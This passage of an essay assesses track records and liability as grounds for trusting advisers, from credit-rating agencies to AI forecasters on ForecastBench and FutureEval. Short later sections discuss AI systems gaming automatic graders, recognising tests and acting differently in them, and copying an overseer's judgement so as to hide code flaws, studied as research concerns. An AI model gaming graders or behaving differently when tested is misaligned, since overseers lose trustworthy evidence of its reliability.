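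Too much pessimism also harms people who weren't parties to the advice. Sharma, Adhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that after the Act, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar companies without ratings. They attribute this to fear of a further downgrade. The comparison with unrated companies makes the recovery a less likely explanation than it would be in a simple before-and-after study. The study shows a harmful effect of the pressure on agencies, but not how much of that pressure came from lawsuits.

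### What liability provides that a record cannot

Liability can compensate the person harmed, and it can apply to conduct that no scoring system covered. Moffatt, the Air Canada customer, didn't need a log of the chatbot's answers or a rule for grading them, since a tribunal could decide afterwards whether the airline had been careless. Most advice is also given without a log or a grading rule. Even where a record exists, its keeper had to define the outcome in advance, so it can miss a kind of harm that nobody thought to list but that a court can still deal with.

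A lawsuit can also force an adviser to produce evidence. A track record shows that an AAA bond defaulted, but not whether the agency made an honest mistake or ignored a report it already had. When disasters are rare, results might take centuries to expose a fund like Oz's, which sells hurricane insurance and presents the premiums as evidence of skill, but anyone who saw its contracts would understand what it was doing in an afternoon.

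Carr (2018) writes that rating agencies successfully defended many lawsuits, but that the crisis and the legal response to it produced extensive records of their conduct, including their acknowledgement that ratings at the peak of the bubble were false. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and several states that it had defrauded investors before the crisis. Those ratings predated the Dodd-Frank Act, so agencies already faced some legal risk without it. Bradshaw (2021) argues that agencies should face more liability because it would deter fraud and encourage them to investigate properly.

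People who sue often get access to evidence too late for it to help them. Guo describes a case in which Lloyds Bank sued Moody's over its ratings of notes from a company called National Century. In 2008 a federal court in Ohio suggested that the bank should have identified the documents that had alerted Moody's to the problem. But under the rules for such cases, the bank couldn't demand documents until the court had rejected Moody's request to dismiss the complaint. Congress meant the Act to make that first stage easier for plaintiffs.

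### Would symmetric penalties keep these benefits?

If an adviser faced the same penalty for a false warning as for a missed one, she would warn only when the risk exceeded 50%. She would not warn an investor about a bond with a 40% chance of default. Equal penalties for a yes-or-no warning only change the threshold at which she warns. To learn the probability, the investor would have to make the penalty depend on the number the adviser states.

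A court could in principle make advisers pay damages based on their Brier scores. Suppose a client stands to lose $1 million, the adviser honestly says the risk is 30%, and she must pay $1 million times her Brier penalty. If the loss happens, she pays $490,000, less than half of what the client lost. If it doesn't, she pays $90,000 to a client who has lost nothing. She would expect to pay $210,000 on average even if her work was faultless, so she would have to charge at least that much or refuse to advise, as the agencies did in 2010. With a fine a thousand times smaller, she would still minimize her expected payment by reporting her true estimate, but the fine would be too small to compensate the client.

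Ordinary lawsuits over false warnings have other problems. Companies that received low grades would have the best claim, and letting them sue would increase the pressure to give high grades. A warning that prevents a disaster also looks false afterwards, so an engineer whose advice saved a dam might have to defend herself in court. And any penalty that depends on a stated probability needs an agreed outcome to grade that probability against, so it can't cover cases that nobody scored, as liability otherwise can.

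Another way to remove the bias is to check the adviser's care in cases chosen at random, instead of only after a loss. A pessimistic rating would then not protect the adviser from a charge of careless work. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, an SEC office already does part of this. It examines every registered agency each year and has found serious failures to follow procedures. But according to the 2023 petition, the office doesn't disclose in its public reports which agency was responsible for which failure, so investors can't use them to choose between agencies.

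## What do the public records of AI forecasters show?

AI forecasters already have the kind of public record that investors lack for rating agencies. They give probabilities before the event, an outside body grades them by a published rule, and readers can compare them with skilled people. The main records come from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, a test run by Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts.

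### How the two tests work

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank of several thousand open questions. Software updates the bank every night and draws a new set of questions every two weeks. Half of the questions, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, now come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The software uses public datasets and fixed templates to write the other half, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

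AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline. The sets originally contained 1,000 questions, partly so that nobody could answer them all by hand in that time. Teams gain nothing by skipping hard questions, because a missing forecast is scored as 50%. They must also answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, but adjusts it because some rounds are harder than others. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score that the market's own price would have received. It compares AI models with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered a sample of 200 questions in July 2024. At that time, the superforecasters' median was clearly more accurate than every AI model, and the best models were only about as accurate as the median forecast from a survey of the general public.

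FutureEval runs in seasons of a few months. In spring 2026, 173 AI systems ("bots") answered 297 forecasting questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones wouldn't affect the selection. It compared these bots' combined forecasts with the professionals'.

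On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates a team's lead by multiplying the difference between the two teams' log scores by 100. If the professionals said 61%, the bots said 50%, and the event happened, the professionals would lead by about 20 points.

### Why the questions are about the future

Testing AI systems on events that have already happened would be much quicker, but a system might know the answers. Researchers used to deal with this by asking about events after the date a model's training data ended. Karger and colleagues point out that this date is often an estimate, and that later stages of training can add newer facts. A system with a search tool can also find articles written or updated after the event.

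A small leak of answers can greatly improve a model's score. If a model's true Brier score is 0.20, but it has seen the answers to one question in five and gets those exactly right, it will score 0.16. Readers can't tell from the score whether the improvement came from memory or foresight. Developers also have a financial reason not to search thoroughly for leaks.

In *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus said that most claims of AI matching the best human forecasters were based on tests on past events, and that nobody had reliably reproduced them in large live tests. This suspicion was justified then, but live results have since reached the level many of those claims described.

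Live tests have drawbacks too. Nobody can rerun one exactly, because the web pages a system searched will have changed. Live tests are also slow. The longest forecasts in ForecastBench are for ten years ahead, and the first of those won't come due until 2034, so the records so far mostly cover weeks and months.

### The results by December 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched its superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

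The test comparing Cassi's accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data are therefore insufficient to distinguish these systems from the superforecasters, which doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The institute cautions that the results fit parity better than AI superiority and could change as more questions resolve.

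Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because many concern unusual, one-off events. On dataset questions, where it helps to look up many figures quickly, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in early results.

FutureEval shows the same change over a longer period. A negative number in the last column means that the bots may have been ahead.

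| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer lead, so if the two sides were equally good, luck would almost always produce a gap at least that large. The summer interval in the table is calculated from that p-value, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about nine points, or 2.8 standard errors. The fall from 20 points is far too large to be noise, but the summer round could easily have missed a real lead of five points for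 either side.

The best individual people are still slightly ahead of the best individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots would have lost to the professionals by 12 points, so AI forecasters as a group have a much worse record than the best ten bots.

AI has done best in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete as individuals. AFP reported that AI systems took first and second place in the round that ended in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. In the previous round, people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. The Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that every such contest involves a lot of luck. A contest with many entrants also favours those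 who gamble on extreme forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares the Cup to an exhibition match, although he works with Preseen and would gain from taking the result more seriously.

All these results are for ordinary questions, and AI systems were still behind the best people on conditional ones. The results also come mostly from specialised systems. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind those systems, and according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, good supporting software is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying model. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a forecast is therefore not using the system that earned the record.

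### Is the human comparison fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the institute's announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main complaint is correct. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas its own forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers.

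Because of the two-year gap, the people and the newer AI systems have never answered the same questions. The comparison depends entirely on how well the benchmark adjusts for difficulty, and the institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The human sample is also small. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, compared with more than 3,000 for some AI entries.

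A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the paper compares a single AI model with the median forecast of a group of people, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This may also make the comparison unfair to AI, though less so for Cassi, whose system combines several forecasts too.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but had published no results by early December. Until it does, FutureEval is the better evidence on whether AI has caught up, because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human comparison up to date, and said that the professionals had won every season by a large margin. That was roughly true until mid-2025, but not in either 2026 season.

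### What would copying the market score?

Good Judgment also complains that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives participants the market price from ten days before the deadline. The institute had reported that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Market prices are hard to beat, so a forecaster who only copied them would look quite skilled.

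*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, calculates the score a forecaster would get on ForecastBench by copying the market price. ForecastBench subtracts the market's penalty from the forecaster's, so anyone who submitted the price on the day of the deadline would get an adjusted score of zero. The price that participants see is ten days older and slightly less accurate. Over 3,175 resolved questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the deadline price, so copying it gives an adjusted penalty of 0.0076.

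The public leaderboard converts these penalties to an index on which higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. It adds the market's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 in August, to the adjusted penalty and takes the square root:

index = 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) ≈ 70.9.

A forecaster who copies the price shown therefore scores 70.9, and anyone below that would have done better to copy.

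| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple AI set-ups, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same set-ups, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

About three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying the market price shown. Without the price, the simple set-ups did little better than answering 50% every time. That matters to a client whose question has no market, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time, although Cassi's more elaborate system might do much better.

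Dominus then checked which differences could be luck. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus drew 2,000 new samples from that entry's questions to see how much its average score varied. Even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would pass a test that one entry in 40 passes by luck.

The analysis allows for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the results it accepts as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To count on its own, the smallest must be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. The limit for the second smallest is twice that, for the third three times, and so on. Among entries that did better than the market, Cassi had the smallest p-value, 0.004, and the superforecasters came next with 0.017, so neither passes. Many of the entries that did worse than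 the market had tiny p-values, and the limit had risen to about 0.04 by the 442nd. The correction therefore leaves 442 entries significantly worse than the market and none significantly better.

The test compares each entry with the deadline price, which has an adjusted score of zero, but participants saw only the older price. The analysis is therefore slightly unfair in describing the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, since some may have matched or beaten it. For the same reason, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price they saw by more than these p-values suggest.

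Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should get an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. I think this argument holds for the superforecasters, who were chosen as the benchmark's human standard before anyone knew their scores. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it had beaten hundreds of entries on the same leaderboard, and a winning score is usually partly due to luck.

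This evidence doesn't show that the leading systems copy market prices. A good forecaster will often agree with a good market, and Dominus warns that resemblance to a price is not evidence of how a system reached its forecast. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them when explaining their answers. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group, Vaticinus Research, finds that general AI models add almost nothing to a market price while superforecasters add much more. But it also uses ForecastBench's data, including the same single round of human forecasts, so it is not independent support.

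Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system did as well as the market but no better, and according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The Federal Reserve schedules only eight rate-setting meetings a year, so the test covers fewer than twenty decisions. It also used past events, though with precautions against leaking the outcomes to the system.

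Someone who sees only the published index can mistake a falling score for worsening forecasts, even if they understand how the index works. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they hadn't made a forecast since 2024. The newer questions had been harder for the market to predict, which raised the average that the index adds to everyone's penalty. The score for copying the deadline price fell from 76.3 to 72.3 over the same period.

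### Records of admitting ignorance

A forecaster who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can say 50%. Most people ask AI systems for facts rather than forecasts, and the equivalent answer to a factual question is "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models give that answer using AA-Omniscience, a large set of factual questions. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, it counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know.

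In late 2026, leading AI models guessed on between 4% and 59% of the factual questions they could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the lowest rates, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, along with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 59% is large.

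A high guessing rate doesn't necessarily make a model's answers less reliable, so a client needs to know both that rate and the share of questions the model answers correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of these guessing rates, but it also had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten, a guessing rate of 60%. Another knows only 40 answers and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60, a rate of 10%. Each gives six wrong answers, but these make up 6% of the first model's answers and 13% of the second's.

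A test's scoring rule can also encourage guessing. If only correct answers count, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model to guess. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, that threshold rises to 75%. No single threshold suits every client, as with warnings about bonds.

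## Does an AI system's record hold for cases outside it?

A client always wants advice about a new case, but a track record covers only past ones. The usual problem with human advisers is that they have too few past cases. AI systems largely remove that problem but introduce several others, some of which don't shrink as the record grows.

### What scale adds

A person who answers one forecasting question per working day may need 63 years, or about 16,500 questions, to show that she is slightly better than a close rival. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch that took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. At that rate, sixty copies of the system could make 16,500 forecasts in a day for $132,000, but the wait for the outcomes would be no shorter.

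One record can apply to every identical copy of an AI system. Those copies can advise everyone at once, so users can share the cost of compiling the record. A surgeon's record, by contrast, helps only the patients she has time to treat.

A record keeper can also ask an AI system the same question again in a different form, which works badly with people because they remember their first answer. If one copy gives a bill a 30% chance of passing and a fresh copy gives it a 50% chance of failing, the record keeper can tell before the vote that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

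AI can also write the questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access turned them into 14,073 draft questions, and other agents removed any that were vague, trivial or hard to settle. After that filtering and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained. A few months later, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcomes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was used when their answers differed.

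A human expert then checked 100 of the results and found four mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were well formed and that the agents settled about 95% correctly. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, so settling all 1,499 that way would have taken about 325 hours. The questions may be slightly worse than the 96% estimate suggests, because outside forecasters who read a sample of 149 judged 8% to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Metaculus has had to cancel a similar share of its human-written questions.

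In two of the four mistakes, the agents recorded a yes as a no or the reverse. Reversing about 2% of outcomes has little effect on a comparison between forecasters on ordinary questions, but it would ruin a record of rare harms, because an event with a 0.1% chance would appear to happen about 2.1% of the time.

### Training on the score

A score makes a human adviser more honest only if she cares about it, but developers can use scores to change an AI system even if the system doesn't fear losing anything. The system answers each question several times, the developers score each answer against the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

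Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Tetlock, tried this with an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained the model on 7,076 questions about past news events, showing it only articles from before each outcome, and repeated the training with five proper scoring rules. They then tested each version on 965 new questions. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

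| Scoring rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| A rule that puts most weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Training a language model on the Brier score cut its Brier score on new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who always gave that figure would have scored 0.204. The model's skill relative to this baseline roughly doubled, from 9% to 19%. All the scoring rules compared reward honesty in theory, but the model learned different habits from them in a limited amount of training. Turtel and colleagues ran the main comparison only once per rule, so the small differences between rules may be luck.

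In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a different open model to search for news as well as forecast, and had it forecast each event on several dates. They scored it with Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. The untrained model was only slightly better than giving every outcome an equal chance, which would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. Even after training, the model typically gave the actual outcome only about two-thirds of the probability that a prediction-market crowd did.

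The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a proper score. GRPO, a popular method, compares several answers to the same question and usually divides their scores by the spread of those scores. Ye and colleagues show that this division can destroy the incentive to be honest.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the system's answers are all close to 70%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point lowers the Brier penalty by about 0.006 if the event happens and raises it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. These changes balance on average, because 0.7 × 0.006 equals 0.3 × 0.014. But the scores are also more spread out when the event doesn't happen, by the same ratio of 0.014 to 0.006, so dividing by the spread makes the two changes equal in size. The 70% of cases that push the forecast up then outweigh the 30% that push it down, so the system learns to exaggerate.

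In the experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the outcome given the highest probability was correct. Someone who only counted correct calls would have missed the problem. Leaving out the division solves it, and Turtel and colleagues also left it out.

### New versions

An AI system's track record covers only the version that was tested. AI companies update their models often, and the new versions usually do better on average, but a better average can hide new mistakes. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of several small open models. From a test of 164 programming problems, they examined 43 to 125 that the old version had solved, depending on the model, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of them. On a school arithmetic problem, an older version of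 Alibaba's Qwen correctly answered 7,425, and its successor answered 2,925.

Newer versions of commercial models can also fail on cases that older versions got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge whether search results are relevant. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older version had got right.

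A company might change a system without renaming it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests an unannounced change as the cause. One failure is weak evidence of that, since a model can give different answers to the same request even when nothing has changed.

Forecasting records are especially likely to be out of date because the outcomes take so long to arrive. Google released Gemini 3 Pro after Bosse and colleagues had written their questions but before they had settled them. They had saved the background research that OpenAI's GPT-5 gathered in October, so they could give the new model the same questions and information. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. Reusing saved questions and research is a quick way to start a record for a new version, as long as its training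 data doesn't include the answers.

The old version's record is still a reasonable starting point. A client can assume the new version is about as good, then look for a fresh test on the kinds of cases he cares about most. He can also send risky cases to the old version, if the company still offers it. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that the new version was about to fail where the old one had succeeded, but none worked best for every task and update.

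### Ten thousand cases that count as 99

Correlated errors make a record less informative than its length suggests. Suppose an AI system's advice is right 90% of the time. The variance of a single case, v, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If a record has n independent cases, the variance of the observed success rate is v/n. If instead every pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, there are n(n−1) extra terms of ρv in the variance of the total number of successes. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the success rate:

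[nv + n(n−1)ρv] / n² = (v/n) × [1 + (n−1)ρ].

A record of m independent cases has a variance of v/m, so it is equally informative when

m = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.01 between cases, a record of 10,000 cases carries about as much information as 99 independent ones. A million cases would still count as fewer than 100, because the equivalent number of independent cases, m, can never exceed 1/ρ. Ann needed 660 independent questions to show that she was better than Bob, so no number of questions with this correlation would be enough.

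A correlation of only 0.01 between outcomes in the same month would arise if the system's success rate varied from month to month, typically by three percentage points either side of 90%. Ten thousand cases from one month would measure that month's rate to within about 0.3 points, but the long-run rate could easily be three points higher or lower.

Questions about the same events are one source of correlation. Of Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions, 121 concerned diplomacy over the Gaza war, and a single surprise could have settled many of them. Ye and colleagues tested their system on 797 forecasts of only 230 events, so they based their margins of error on the events rather than the forecasts. Other record keepers can similarly group cases by subject or month and measure how much the success rate varies between groups.

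A track record doesn't reveal errors from a shared cause that hasn't appeared yet. An AI system with a spotless record over 300,000 cases could misunderstand a drug approved last week and give the same dangerous advice to everyone who takes it. A doctor with the same misunderstanding would harm only her own patients.

Asking several AI systems also helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, with n as the number of models, the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When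 all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli found that differences in difficulty between items explained little of the shortfall.

Other studies also find that different AI models tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that 30 numerical estimates from different models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of that result, because they make every model look wrong on the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors, so second opinions from AI may become less independent as the systems improve.

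Correlated advisers can still be worth consulting. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a panel's majority will converge on the right answer as the panel grows if the shared causes never make its members less accurate than a coin toss. If the causes sometimes do, adding more members cannot guarantee that the majority will be right.

### Outside the tested subjects

AI forecasters earned their records largely on subjects such as politics, economics and sport. Progress in AI itself seems much harder to forecast. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November, AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

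One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists many other misses in the same direction. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, would be 32% by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people's, but the score reached 94% by September.

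AI experts' forecasts were also too cautious, but they were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who have the best record of forecasting world events. A client who chose between the two groups by that record would have picked the worse advisers on AI.

Faster progress than expected would cause all of these misses, so they count as fewer separate mistakes than the number listed. But a forecaster who is wrong about one trend will give bad advice on every question that depends on it.

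Forecasters have been right about some things in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test results exaggerate what AI can do at work. Test-based estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete are 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated AI's test scores more than its practical usefulness.

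Clients also have to decide which subjects a record covers. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking two AI forecasters how likely a US-China treaty to slow down AI was, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He rejected both answers because he thought the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, but admitted that it looked bad to do this the first time they challenged his views.

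He may be right about the treaty. But clients who see a forecast before deciding whether the record covers it will tend to decide that it doesn't when the forecast is unwelcome. Deciding beforehand is safer, and they can do this by checking how many similar questions the system has answered and how well it scored on them.

### When the average isn't enough

A high average can hide failures even on familiar, easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

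Occasional random lapses are enough to cause a drop of this size. A model that is right 97% of the time and fails at random will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but fifty in a row only 22% of the time. A client with one question can go by the average, but someone who gives an AI system a task with fifty steps needs to know how often it completes all of them.

The average also combines very different kinds of questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a client who wants photographs described can expect worse results than one who sends only text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so models may make fewer mistakes on everyday questions.

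Some models can also recognise tests, so their behaviour in a test may differ from their behaviour in use.

### Questions nobody can check

A record keeper can't check the answers to some questions, such as whether a long computer program contains a flaw too subtle for any reviewer to find. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training based only on a system's behaviour can't guarantee honest answers to such questions, even if the system has answered thousands of checkable questions truthfully.

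One paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. In one of the paper's examples, developers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If all the training code is simple enough for the engineer to mark without mistakes, the system can get full marks either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying whether the engineer would think it is correct. The two strategies give different answers only when the code has a flaw that the engineer would miss. In that case, the first strategy reports the flaw, and the second says the code is fine.

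Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer's mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn, any system that gets the best possible marks in all circumstances must be copying the engineer's judgement. They also prove that if the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other code, a training method that selects only for good performance may still produce a system that copies the engineer's judgement.

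The second result doesn't show how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine what happens inside the system. Both results also assume that the developers and the system understand the questions in the same way. But the problem also applies to track records. A record contains only cases that somebody could check, so the honest system and the copying system could have identical records, however long.

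Forecasts are less vulnerable than code reviews because time usually reveals the outcome. But Bosse and colleagues found a predictable weakness in their automatic graders. Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept search-result snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. A system trained on enough of these grades could score better by predicting the grader's verdict than by predicting the real outcome.

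Sometimes a better check becomes available later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Testers can create a similar situation by planting code flaws that an ordinary engineer would miss, then asking the system about them. A system that copies the engineer would say the code is fine. This test doesn't cover flaws that the testers don't know how to make.

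### Do we need to understand a system to rely on it?

Some people think a good enough record makes understanding unnecessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Goldman, who argued that laypeople can learn from an expert's correct eclipse predictions, is also the best-known defender of reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. An explanation can also give false confidence. In Tetlock's study, the experts who applied one big idea to everything did worse than chance.

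The opposing argument is that a process is reliable only over some range of cases, and a record doesn't show where that range ends. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken that a farmer feeds every day until he wrings its neck. Knowing why farmers keep chickens would have helped the chicken predict this, whereas a longer record of meals would not.

Which argument is stronger depends on how closely the new case resembles the old ones. Doctors could rely on aspirin in 1960 because their patients had much the same bodies as patients in 1900. A client with an ordinary question about next month's election is in a similar position, and would gain little from knowing how the AI system works. Someone asking about a newly approved drug, or about code that nobody can check, needs a separate reason to think the system is reliable there too. That reason could come from tests with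 planted flaws or from examining how the system works internally, but not from more cases of the old kind.

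## Where do records already decide how far an AI system is trusted?

In practice, people give an AI system real work under supervision before they know exactly where it is reliable, then use the results to decide how much supervision to keep. This is already happening in at least three cases in the United States. Nolla Health, a company in Utah, has an AI that prescribes acne treatments. Waymo runs driverless taxis. The National Hurricane Center, the government body that forecasts tropical storms, uses an AI model from Google DeepMind.

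| | Nolla Health | Waymo | DeepMind's hurricane model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the record | Physicians' agreement with the AI, escalations, side effects | Crashes per mile | Errors in storms' predicted paths and strength |
| Who checks it | Physicians, the state, outside auditors | Waymo, regulators, insurers' researchers | The Hurricane Center, outside meteorologists |
| Effect of a good record | Physicians review fewer prescriptions | Access to more roads and cities | Forecasters rely on it more |
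| Effect of a bad record | Physicians review everything again | The state restricts the permit | Forecasters rely on it less |
| Who pays for harm | The company or its insurer, possibly a physician | The company or its insurer | Usually the victims |

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla's AI uses a face scan and a questionnaire to choose from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case involving an escalation or a side effect. To move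 up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

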